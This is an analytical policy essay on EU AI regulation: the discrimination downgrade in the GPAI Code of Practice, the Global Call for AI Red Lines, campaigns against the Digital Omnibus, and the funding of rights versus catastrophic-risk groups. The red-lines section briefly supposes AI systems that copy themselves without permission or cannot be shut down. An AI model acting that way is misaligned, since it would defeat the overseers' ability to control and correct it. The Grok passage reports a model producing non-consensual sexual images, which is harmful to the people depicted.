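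That reply matters for the crowding-out charge because companies had written these frameworks mainly around weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy, the concerns of AI safety research. If the chairs took the frameworks as a model because companies already used them, rights would get less attention even if nobody in the process wanted that.

The signatories blamed the effort to get companies to sign, which they feared had put the chairs under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". They did not blame catastrophic-risk nonprofits, two of which had also signed, or ask the chairs to remove any of the four compulsory risks.

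Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, writing in Tech Policy Press that week, used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to show what could go wrong. R1 fell below the Act's computing threshold, according to its makers, but the Commission could still designate it because of its many users. Testers had found bias and harmful content, and several data protection authorities had opened investigations. If DeepSeek had signed the third draft, they argued, it could have avoided meaningful work on any of these problems, because even if the Commission designated the model for its number of users, the company would have had to assess mainly the dangers that come with capability.

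### What a provider must do under the final text

The chairs changed the appendix again before July. The final chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) changed "selecting" risks to "identifying" them and replaced the optional list with five broad types of risk, covering health, safety, security, fundamental rights and harm to society in general.

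| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | On the main list, partly as large-scale disinformation | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | On the main list, in last place | Optional | Company must consider it, and assess it fully if it counts as systemic |
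| Privacy | Not on the main list | Optional | Same as discrimination |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Not on the main list | Optional | Same as discrimination |

A company that signs must now deal with a possible risk to rights in the following order.

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, based on the five types. The chairs give examples that companies "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, free expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The company must also take account of past incidents and of information from the AI Office.
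2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The possible sources include "discriminatory bias", a disregard for fundamental rights, and the number of people and businesses using the model.
3. It decides which of these risks meet every part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the link to high-impact capabilities.
4. It analyses every risk that passes, tests the model for it and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

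For the four compulsory risks, now called "specified" risks, the company skips the first three steps and goes straight to the analysis. To decide whether a specified risk is acceptable, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. For discrimination, it may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. This is sensible because nobody has agreed on a scale for dangerous levels of bias, but it also makes a lenient judgement easier to defend.

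The chairs thus kept their own reading of the law. Capability is an essential condition in the third step, and reach, a contributing factor, cannot replace it. In the dialect example, the developer would now have to put discrimination on its list, consider the bias and the number of users, and reach a decision. It could still conclude that older models are just as biased and stop there.

If a company decided that a fundamental-rights risk was systemic, it would have to run up-to-date tests for that risk and monitor the model after release. Independent outside evaluators would normally have to test for it too. The company could also consult affected groups, although the chairs list this only as one possible method. Before release, the company must send the AI Office a report describing how it searched for risks of all five types, so officials can question a company that never looked for discrimination.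 The chairs do not expressly require a reason for each risk that a company rejects.

An exemption from outside testing could weaken this for familiar harms. A company need not bring in outside evaluators if its new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as one if the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Years of use without an attack offer some reassurance about weapons risks, but an older model can have harmed many people through bias without anyone measuring the harm.

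Rights also appear in one of the specified risks, harmful manipulation, which the chairs say could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". This would cover a model that tries to change people's beliefs by targeting them for their religion or ethnicity, but not one that gives them worse marks for the same reason.

### Verdicts on the final text

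Rights groups and legislators agreed that the final July text was better than the March draft. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works on video and trustworthy information, called the final text "welcome and more balanced" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) and praised its wider approach to systemic risk. It still thought that officials had put private-sector interests ahead of civil society's requests on rights.

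Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Benifei welcomed important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but added that model providers had also "obtained important concessions". He also joined Voss and three other members of Parliament in complaining that the Commission had allowed late cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. Most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. Voss wrote that the group still considered the Code narrower than the Act.

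The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology industry group, thought the Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, although it acknowledged that the safety measures were simpler than before.

Analysts largely agree about what companies must do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the chapter as requiring companies to assess the four specified risks and to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. ALLAI (2025) describes the same process. Neither says how often a company will find that a rights risk qualifies.

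Hacker and colleagues doubt that it will happen often. They call the outcome a compromise but criticise its "fundamental rights gap", because the list of specified risks contains almost nothing on rights beyond the passage on manipulation. The indirect route leaves it uncertain whether companies and the AI Office will consider discrimination in practice. Hacker and colleagues would treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk even under the present law, partly because the Code mentions it. In the long run, they want legislators to separate the question of which risks are systemic from the question of which companies must deal with them, as the negotiators did. Legislators could then limit the duties to the largest developers without denying that smaller models can cause systemic harm.

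Their doubts seem justified, but the Code has changed in substance since March. A company that wants to exclude the risk of discrimination must now examine it first and tell a regulator how it did so.

### Practice since July 2025

There is little public evidence of how companies use this process. The nine frameworks in the joint letter predate the final Code, so they do not show what signatories have done since. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and a report on each model. Officials can therefore see how a company dealt with discrimination, but outsiders can see only what the company publishes. This is why the members of Parliament cared about the cuts to public transparency.

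In the AI Office's guidelines, the Commission sided with the chairs on high-impact capabilities. A company that rejects a rights risk because weaker models also carry it can now cite the Commission's interpretation, though the Commission can still disagree about the facts.

In a widely reported case, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Hacker and colleagues treat this as a nearly perfect example of a risk that arises when a model is combined with a large platform. Like the best models, older and simpler image generators can "undress" people in photographs, so on a strict capability test, a developer could argue that the risk is not systemic, however many people it hurts.

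X is large enough for the Digital Services Act to apply, so the Commission had another law it could use, much as the chairs had argued. But it could use it only because the chatbot ran on a very large platform. A smaller website offering the same images, made with the same model, would have fallen into the gap that CDT described.

### Who caused the downgrade

Companies had a motive to influence the code and access to its drafters. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for assessing the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination to become optional, and the next draft made it so. The chairs justified the third draft partly on the grounds that it fit frameworks companies already used. At a workshop for civil society on 24 March, a speaker said the requirements on companies needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The Tech Policy Press article that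 reported this remark does not name the speaker, because the workshop's rules forbade it, but its wording suggests that the speaker was one of the drafters. The article concluded that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests".

The chairs' reading was more than an excuse for giving way, since they repeated it in July, when the drafting was over and they had nothing left to bargain for, and asked the Commission to enforce it. Hacker and colleagues found the reading broadly correct as a matter of law, although they wanted a different result. The reading also explains the odd mixture in the optional list, which included major accidents and damage to infrastructure alongside discrimination.

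But the capability reading cannot explain the timing of the change. The definition of systemic risk was the same in November 2024 as in March 2025, and discrimination was on the main list in the first draft and stayed compulsory until the third. Something other than the law led the chairs to apply the definition more strictly. Written comments from hundreds of participants or the chairs' own further work may have persuaded them. The companies' requests are the only possible cause with published evidence that matches the change so closely. Most likely, company pressure prompted the change and the capability reading gave the chairs a respectable ground for accepting it.

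The same interests help explain which risks companies still had to assess. Companies already tested their models for weapons and cyberattack risks under their own frameworks, so keeping these tests compulsory cost them relatively little. Measuring discrimination across every use of a model, in many languages, would have been new and expensive, and might have exposed them to lawsuits.

There is little evidence that catastrophic-risk nonprofits caused the change. The Future Society and Pour Demain publicly opposed it, and in their letters the critics did not accuse any such nonprofit of asking for it. FLI's missing signature is weak evidence that it supported the change, since FLI too had criticised the advantages that large technology firms enjoyed in the process. Staff of The Future Society have continued to raise these issues. In an article with Kolt, Gardhouse and Oueslati, both senior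 associates there, conclude that the AI Act deals inadequately with the threats to privacy and fair treatment from AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. The article received funding from two foundations that support much catastrophic-risk work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

Moving discrimination off the list also does not look like a trade between the rights and catastrophic-risk agendas. Weapons, cyber offence and loss of control were on the list from the start, so their inclusion did not depend on the change. Companies did not have to spend the resources they saved on preventing catastrophe, and there is no evidence that they did.

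The influence of catastrophic-risk ideas is harder to dismiss. Six of the nine people who led the systemic-risk groups had worked mainly on the dangers of advanced models. To someone with that background, it would seem natural to base the definition on frontier capabilities and leave risks such as discrimination to other laws. The company frameworks that the chairs drew on grew out of similar concerns, which could have made the chairs more willing to accept what Google and Microsoft requested.

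The background of those six people is not conclusive, though. All nine chairs and vice-chairs signed the July statement, including Marietje Schaake and Marta Ziosi, the two with a background in rights work. Bengio had led the *International AI Safety Report*, which treats bias and privacy violations as well-established harms of general-purpose AI. The same nine people had also originally put discrimination on the compulsory list, and they later restored some of its status after legislators and both groups of nonprofits objected.

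## Joint campaigns since 2025 for red lines and against weakening the AI Act

In March 2025, rights groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits signed a joint letter against the third draft of the Code of Practice. Two larger campaigns followed, in which both had reason to want binding rules. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree internationally to ban the most dangerous forms of AI. In Brussels, organisations opposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed much of the AI Act and entered into force in July 2026.

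The two coalitions barely overlapped. Only two organisations backed the call for red lines and also signed any of five prominent letters on the AI Act: The Future Society, which helped run the red lines campaign, and TIC Council, a trade body for testing and inspection companies.

### What the red lines call asked for

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The head of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, helped to organise it. All three organisations work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. The call urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its list of dangers begins with engineered pandemics and ends with "systematic human rights violations".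 It separately warns about losing control of AI.

The organisers published ten examples of possible red lines. Six concern what people do with AI:

- giving it authority over nuclear launches
- letting weapons kill without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- passing a system off as a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors
- swaying whole populations with persuasive abilities beyond those of human experts

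The other four concern what the systems can do. They would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without permission, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. The organisers took the shutdown rule from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 text that dozens of civil-society organisations had supported.

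Rights groups would recognise several of these examples as their own concerns. For children, the organisers proposed compulsory child-rights impact assessments before release, one of the rights groups' preferred tools. But they did not endorse any particular red line and left the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, so signatories could not know whether the eventual agreement would cover surveillance.

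The organisers described red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". That is a sensible way to begin a negotiation, but it works against many rights demands because governments want to use the technology those demands would restrict. Many police forces want facial recognition, for example, whereas no government gains much from letting a machine launch its missiles. For their surveillance example, the organisers relied on a non-binding recommendation that all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted.

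Rights groups were meanwhile asking for narrower and less popular prohibitions. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine organisations objected that the AI Act still lets police and migration authorities use emotion recognition, and lets European companies export systems they are banned from selling in the EU. Neither practice is among the ten examples.

### Who signed the call

eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that more than 70 organisations, many of them dedicated to AI safety, backed the call at its launch. More than 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent individuals eventually signed. The organisations include the Center for AI Safety, Conjecture and the campaign group PauseAI. Max Tegmark signed as an individual, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Pour Demain are not on the list of organisations.

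Some rights-focused organisations also signed, including Connected by Data, one of the three coordinators of the open letter against the Bletchley Park summit, the African digital-rights group Paradigm Initiative, the Manushya Foundation and a network against online hate. Several leaders signed as individuals, including Beeban Kidron, who founded and chairs the 5Rights Foundation, Thibaut Bruttin of Reporters Without Borders, and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed too. Connected by Data's signature suggests that its complaint in 2023 was about priorities and access, not about having rules against catastrophic risks.

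EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe did not sign the call, and they do not appear to have explained why. Any established organisation could apply to sign through a public form, so the lack of an invitation was probably not the reason. Several other explanations are plausible. The call named no specific prohibition that these groups could hold governments to. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security, a few months after rights groups had accused large AI companies of weakening the Code. The groups were also short of time that autumn because they were preparing to fight the Omnibus.

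They may also have distrusted bans based on what a system can do. When the EU later banned certain image generators, the nine organisations said that a developer should not be liable merely because somebody could misuse a general-purpose system or "jailbreak" it (get around its safeguards). They feared that companies would filter lawful material to protect themselves. The same worry could apply to a red line against models that help people make weapons. As far as the public record shows, the six organisations neither supported nor opposed the call.

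### What governments and UN bodies had done

The organisers proposed that states endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would then define clearer ones in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would start them.

The first step failed, since the New Delhi declaration does not mention risk. In its own account, written before the Geneva meeting, the campaign reported six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. A civil-society and academic network under UNESCO set up a subgroup on red lines, and France named AI safety as a priority of its G7 presidency. However, the organisers did not name a government that had offered to sponsor a resolution or open treaty talks.

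They claimed that the Chinese premier Li Qiang, JD Vance and Pope Francis had all backed binding international guardrails. That claim needs some caution, because Francis died five months before the launch and Vance had used his speech at the Paris summit to attack excessive regulation.

According to the organisers, participants in every workshop arrived at the same six areas: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. Mass surveillance, which had been among the published examples, was not one of them. This matters for the crowding-out charge because a rights concern seems to have lost ground inside a campaign that catastrophic-risk nonprofits ran.

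This is some evidence for the charge about framing, but government representatives and researchers from AI companies attended alongside civil society, and officials had their own reasons to avoid the subject of surveillance. The organisers also kept surveillance on their public list. They cite a dispute in early 2026 in which Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to keep the same limits. The department's demands threatened both a rights protection and a weapons restriction, and people could defend the two together.

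### The letters against the Omnibus

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. According to Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, the pause would cover both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models. The demand threatened the articles that rights groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits each cared about most.

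On 9 July, 43 organisations replied with EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The companies had argued that the technical standards for high-risk AI were not ready. The signatories answered that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the delay. They wanted the Commission to enforce the whole Act and to set up the forum through which it was supposed to consult civil society. The Future Society signed alongside Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and ARTICLE 19.

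On 19 November the Commission published its proposal. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the main changes. The high-risk duties would apply only once standards or similar tools were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Companies that exempted their own systems from the high-risk rules would no longer have to register them publicly. Employers would no longer have a direct duty to make sure staff understood the AI they used. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical.

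It left the duties on developers of general-purpose models almost unchanged. One industry group complained to Euronews that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold for systemic risk. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits therefore had far fewer of their own priorities to defend than in July, and fewer of these groups signed the later letters.

| Date | Main demand | Organisations | Catastrophic-risk nonprofits among them |
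|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Do not delay or reopen the AI Act | 43 | The Future Society |
| November 2025 | Stop the rollback of AI, privacy and other digital laws | 127 | None |
| February 2026 | Keep the public register of self-exempted systems | 52 | None |
| 8 April 2026 | Keep regulated products, such as medical devices, under the Act's high-risk rules | 32 | Pour Demain |
| 15 April 2026 | Reject the AI Omnibus altogether | 41 | None |

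The missing signatures do not all have the same explanation. In Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, published just before the proposal, trade unions, environmental groups and digital-rights organisations also defended laws on data protection and online tracking, which catastrophic-risk nonprofits do not usually work on. Their absence from the February letter is harder to explain this way, because the letter was entirely about the AI Act.

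The Act lets a company decide that its hiring or policing tool poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk duties. Access Now's joint statement *A call to EU legislators* argued that companies should have to register these decisions. Without registration, regulators cannot see how many companies have exempted themselves, and a person harmed by such a tool may never learn that there is a decision to challenge. The Commission estimated that dropping the requirement would save each company €100. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits have often argued that developers should not judge their own systems, so they could have supported registration on their own principles.

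Pour Demain defended articles outside its usual field. The dispute in April was over Annex I, which connects the AI Act to existing product safety laws. Parliament wanted to delete the section that brings AI in medical devices, toys, machinery and other products under the high-risk rules. The *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued that this would leave gaps, since the product laws do not explicitly address the special risks of AI. Legislators would then have to amend about twelve other laws to fill them. Pour Demain signed the letter with EDRi, BEUC, CDT Europe, hospital and doctors' associations, and the German testing organisation TÜV.

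A week later EDRi (2026) published a stronger demand, in which 41 organisations asked the EU institutions to reject the proposal on both procedural and substantive grounds. Pour Demain did not sign, but neither did BEUC, CDT Europe or the Ada Lovelace Institute, all of which had signed the week before. Pour Demain's absence is therefore weak evidence about relations between the two groups.

FLI signed none of the five letters, although in late 2023 it had signed a joint letter for fundamental-rights impact assessments. It followed the negotiations in its newsletter, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* included an overview by FLI researcher Eliška Andrš of the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models. This work ran parallel to the joint letters and concerned the part of the law FLI had always cared about most. FLI may have lobbied legislators privately on the high-risk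 duties, but there is no public sign that it did.

Rights-focused organisations defended the whole Act in July 2025, when all of it seemed at risk. After November they concentrated on registration, high-risk duties, sensitive data and the powers of rights bodies. So once rights groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits no longer faced the same threat, each campaigned mainly for its own articles. Pour Demain's April signature was the exception.

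### What changed in the final law

Negotiators first failed to reach a deal, mainly because of the rules for machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. They reached one on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) records the 16 June vote as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

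The campaigners failed to prevent a delay, which was the central question. The duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, but they became fixed dates, as the technology industry group CCIA had requested. EDRi and its partners pointed out that a system already on the market before the December deadline may escape the full duties unless its provider substantially modifies it, which rewards companies for releasing systems early.

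Registration survived in a weaker form. A company that exempts itself must still enter its system in the public database, but no longer has to give its reasons or say in which countries it sells the system. The campaigners deserve some of the credit, as do the EU's data protection authorities and its Economic and Social Committee, which had also objected to hiding these decisions. Parliament and the Council had restored registration before their negotiations with the Commission began, so the signatories of the February letter did not face determined opposition from governments.

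Negotiators also mostly met the demand of the 8 April letter. Under pressure from the German government and industry, they moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, but they kept medical devices and toys in it. They also kept the requirement for fundamental-rights impact assessments. An organisation may refer to its data protection assessment to meet part of this requirement, and EDRi and its partners feared that some would use this to avoid examining harms that do not come from personal data.

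Other protections became weaker. National bodies that protect fundamental rights must rely more on market regulators to obtain documents about high-risk systems. Firms with up to 750 employees can now use simpler documentation. Companies have more freedom to process sensitive data, such as religion or ethnicity, when looking for bias. ECNL wrote in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that legislators had rejected some of the most dangerous changes but still rolled back rights protections.

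Legislators also added two prohibitions, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on systems that create sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not sell such systems in the EU unless the systems have adequate technical safeguards against producing this material. The ban on generating child sexual abuse material, which was part of the call's example on children, entered European law within a year of the call's launch. However, the European AI & Society Fund attributes the push for a ban on sexual deepfakes to the Grok scandal, and there is no sign that the red lines campaign caused it. EDRi and its partners agreed that the harms were severe, but thought that the ban on intimate images was too broad and that legislators had rushed it through the wrong procedure.

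The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office, which both groups might welcome. The Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as scheduled, six days after the Omnibus entered into force.

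No catastrophic-risk nonprofit appears to have asked for the delay to the high-risk rules, and two signed letters against parts of the rollback. Rights-focused organisations could still see the delay as a form of displacement, because their part of the Act waits while the part that covers catastrophic risk is in force. The Commission could point to a practical difference between the two parts, since model developers already had a finished Code and the standards for high-risk systems were late.

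### What helped cooperation and what it cost

Rights groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits cooperated most easily when industry demands threatened the articles of the AI Act that each cared about. In July 2025 companies asked for a pause that would have affected both sets of articles, and The Future Society and the rights groups all asked the Commission to reject it. The Omnibus divided their interests because it mainly threatened the articles that one side cared about.

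Organisations could also decide more easily whether to sign when a campaign concerned an enforceable rule. Pour Demain could read the section of Annex I that Parliament wanted to delete and judge the effect of deleting it. Supporters of the red lines call had no such text. The call's breadth attracted former heads of government and company scientists, but offered less to rights groups that wanted a particular police practice banned. Organisations can at least argue over the wording of a concrete prohibition, though agreeing on one is not always easier, as the quarrel over intimate images showed.

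The wide coalition of April 2026 could agree only on a narrow demand. EDRi and ECNL wanted legislators to reject the whole Omnibus, but in their joint letter with doctors, consumer groups and testing companies they asked them only to preserve Annex I. The testing companies had a commercial interest, since they earn money from compulsory checks. EDRi and ECNL gave up little of their own position, because they also signed the letter calling for full rejection.

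According to the European AI & Society Fund, fighting the Omnibus took time that rights groups needed to plan their own agenda, because a small community with few resources had to analyse 300 pages of technical proposals. Most of their additional support came from outside AI policy. They joined labour, social and environmental organisations in a coalition of 470 groups against the Commission's wider deregulation. The Future Society and Pour Demain each signed one letter, which took little work by comparison, and neither appears to have given up any demand of its own to do so.

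## Whether money and attention for one side reduce them for the other

Besides their practical complaints, rights-focused organisations have a philosophical reason to expect that they will lose out when catastrophic-risk groups gain. In a position paper that AlgorithmWatch published in September 2025, Michele Loi, writing with Müller and Spielkamp, objects to the way longtermists and effective altruists set priorities by expected value. They accept that work on present harms and work on long-term risks could inform each other, but not while one framework "is designed to override the other".

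### How a tiny chance of extinction outweighs a present harm

In a hypothetical example, a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would stop a faulty welfare system from wrongly cutting off 500,000 people. The second would lower the chance that AI causes human extinction by one in a million. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, the second programme saves a million lives on average, which is a larger benefit than the first programme's even if officials count every wrongful cut-off as a death.

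Suppose the officials then learn that the second programme is a thousand times less effective than they thought. It now saves 1,000 lives on average and ranks below the first. Its supporters can reverse the result again by assuming that humanity would otherwise produce a quadrillion more people, a thousand times the earlier figure. The ranking depends on two guesses, since nobody can measure the number of future people or a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of extinction. Müller and Spielkamp call this false precision. Expected-value reasoning works best when people can check the probabilities by repeated trials, as with a coin toss. Estimates of AI risk are experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened.

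The paper's other main objection is that a sum of benefits and harms cannot properly account for rights. On some theories, rights are what the philosopher Robert Nozick called side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much others would benefit. Such a right has no quantity to add. Someone who insists on adding everything up must either leave it out or give it a value, and enough future people will outweigh any finite value. The calculation therefore looks neutral, although its method has already excluded one side's view. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have tried to defend longtermism without assuming that only consequences matter. AlgorithmWatch replies that they still treat people as carriers of value to be added up, not as ends in themselves.

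This is a good argument against anyone who sets priorities purely by such sums, but it is weaker against people who count only the living. About 8 billion people are alive now. A measure that lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing all of them by one in a thousand saves 8 million lives on average, 16 times the number of people in the welfare example. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves 8,000, and the welfare programme ranks higher on the earlier assumption. The ranking now depends on how likely the danger is and how much the measure helps. Both are hard to estimate, but evidence bears on them, and assuming a larger future population can't settle them.

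Smaller disasters matter too. A 1 percent chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, enough to concern any safety regulator. AlgorithmWatch takes a similar view. In a footnote, it says that Anthropic and OpenAI "appropriately prioritize" testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but it objects to their spending on more speculative scenarios. It also worries about AI systems that manipulate users emotionally, a concern that overlaps with harmful manipulation, which the Code of Practice requires companies to assess. The remaining dispute is mostly about loss of control.

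Side-constraints also do not determine how a funder should divide a budget. They forbid a government from violating rights, even to prevent a catastrophe, but a grant for research on biological weapons violates nobody's rights. A funder can accept strict limits on what anyone may do to people and still compare expected benefits when deciding where to spend.

A longtermist could even use the paper's reasoning to justify funding rights work. The paper describes a chain in which rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then cannot deal with threats to its existence. It suggests that longtermists neglect such chains because they are harder to model, though it acknowledges that this needs research. Many rights advocates would dislike this argument because it makes rights valuable only as a means to survival.

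### What the funding totals count

AlgorithmWatch says that the way resources are allocated already reflects the longtermist framework, and cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety. The figure comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong based on an analysis of Open Philanthropy's grant database. It is the total for AI safety since 2017, about 12 percent of everything the organisation had given away. AlgorithmWatch describes it more narrowly, as money for research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

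Campos and Schiff's book chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts Open Philanthropy's total at $330 million by 2023. The two figures only partly confirm each other, because both rest on Open Philanthropy's own records. The chapter also reports a $30 million grant to OpenAI. That grant, about 9 percent of the total, went to an AI developer, not to a group lobbying for rules on developers.

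Other funders on this side are smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, had given about $53 million to AI safety since 2019. The LessWrong post estimated all AI safety funding for 2024 at $111.2 million. One reader had projected $189 million for that year, partly because they guessed that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would give $30 million. The post later estimated FLI's giving at $5 million. Such totals can easily be wrong by tens of millions of dollars.

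Accounts of FLI's own funding also conflict. *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), a review by the European AI & Society Fund, which funds the rights side, describes FLI as "largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation". Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to Campos and Schiff. But FLI says it lives on its 2021 endowment. If that is right, the Fund's description was out of date. A reader of the LessWrong post put the endowment at $600 million in cryptocurrency, perhaps worth half that in cash. That could pay for a great deal of lobbying, although FLI's Brussels team had only three people in late 2022.

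On the rights side, the European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations and passes it to nonprofits. In June 2023, 14 foundations funded it and it supported 30 organisations. Its *Annual report 2025* lists 17 funding partners, 60 organisations and 14 individual fellows in 27 countries. The EU also offered €16 million in a 2023 call for proposals with five priorities, one of which was protecting fundamental rights in the digital age. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, ten foundations in the United States promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

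| Funder or group | Amount or measure | Period | What it covers | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $336 million | 2017 to about 2023 | AI safety worldwide | Its grant database, as counted in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $53 million | Since 2019 | AI safety worldwide | The same post |
| FLI | Roughly $600 million in cryptocurrency | 2021 | An endowment for all its work | A reader's comment on the same post |
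| Ten American foundations | More than $200 million | Promised in November 2023, with no timetable | Present harms from AI | The foundations' announcement |
| European AI & Society Fund | 30 organisations, later 60 | 2023 and 2025 | Public-interest work on AI in Europe | The Fund's own reports |
| EU rights programme | €16 million | One call in 2023 | Five priorities, one of them digital rights | European AI & Society Fund |
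| Industry | 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI | 2023 | Lobbying access | Corporate Europe Observatory |

These figures are not directly comparable. Open Philanthropy's covers several years and the whole world, while the EU's covers one call in one programme. The American foundations' figure is a pledge, whereas Open Philanthropy's counts grants already awarded. The Fund's figures count recipients, so they would rise even if the Fund halved every grant. The industry figures count meetings, which measure access directly but not what companies spend to get it.

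The purpose of the funding matters even more than its period. Much of the AI safety money pays for technical research, and studying the inner workings of language models does not bring a laboratory in California any closer to taking part in drafting in Brussels. A grant of €75,000, the minimum in the EU call, could help pay for a policy officer who attends drafting meetings. A small sum for advocacy may therefore affect a legal text more than a large sum for research.

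The two fields also keep records differently. The count in the LessWrong post deliberately leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Nobody appears to have made an equally full count for the rights side, partly because foundations rarely label the work as AI. The European AI & Society Fund found that most foundations it interviewed described their focus as democracy. A grant to a refugee organisation that challenges automated asylum decisions might be listed only under migration. Funders have probably spent more on rights-related AI work than a search for "artificial intelligence" would find.

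The catastrophic-risk side still probably has more money set aside for AI. The European AI & Society Fund called the European rights field "small and financially precarious", and noted that even EDRi and AlgorithmWatch have fairly small budgets. Both sides have far less money than the AI companies. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, about 30 times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety since 2017.

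### Whether funders moved money from one field to the other

One side could be wealthier than the other without taking anything from it. The Fund's 2023 review is the best source for checking whether money moved from rights work to catastrophic risk, because its researchers interviewed 11 European foundations about their strategies and surveyed the Fund's own grantees.

Foundations gave other reasons for not funding AI work. Some staff thought technology was "too complicated" or too far from their expertise, and some leaders did not want to dilute existing programmes. The Fund had to counter a belief that paying for AI work would take money from a foundation's current priorities, such as disability rights or the environment. It also said that the war in Ukraine, the climate emergency and inflation had squeezed budgets. It did not report that any foundation had stopped funding rights work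 to fund work on catastrophic risk.

The two sides seem to draw mostly on different donors. Established European foundations, many of which see AI as part of their work for democracy, had little contact with the newer foundations built on technology wealth. Exceptions included Luminate and the Omidyar Network, which use technology wealth to support rights work. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, AI safety organisations lost a funder that had given them about $32 million that year. There is no sign that the collapse increased or reduced funding for rights groups.

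Rights groups depend heavily on their own small circle of funders. Two-thirds of the Fund's grantees also received money directly from at least one of its partner foundations, and they relied above all on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate. Several said they were worried about strategic reviews at some of these foundations. A change of priorities at one of the three could hurt European rights groups more than any decision at Open Philanthropy.

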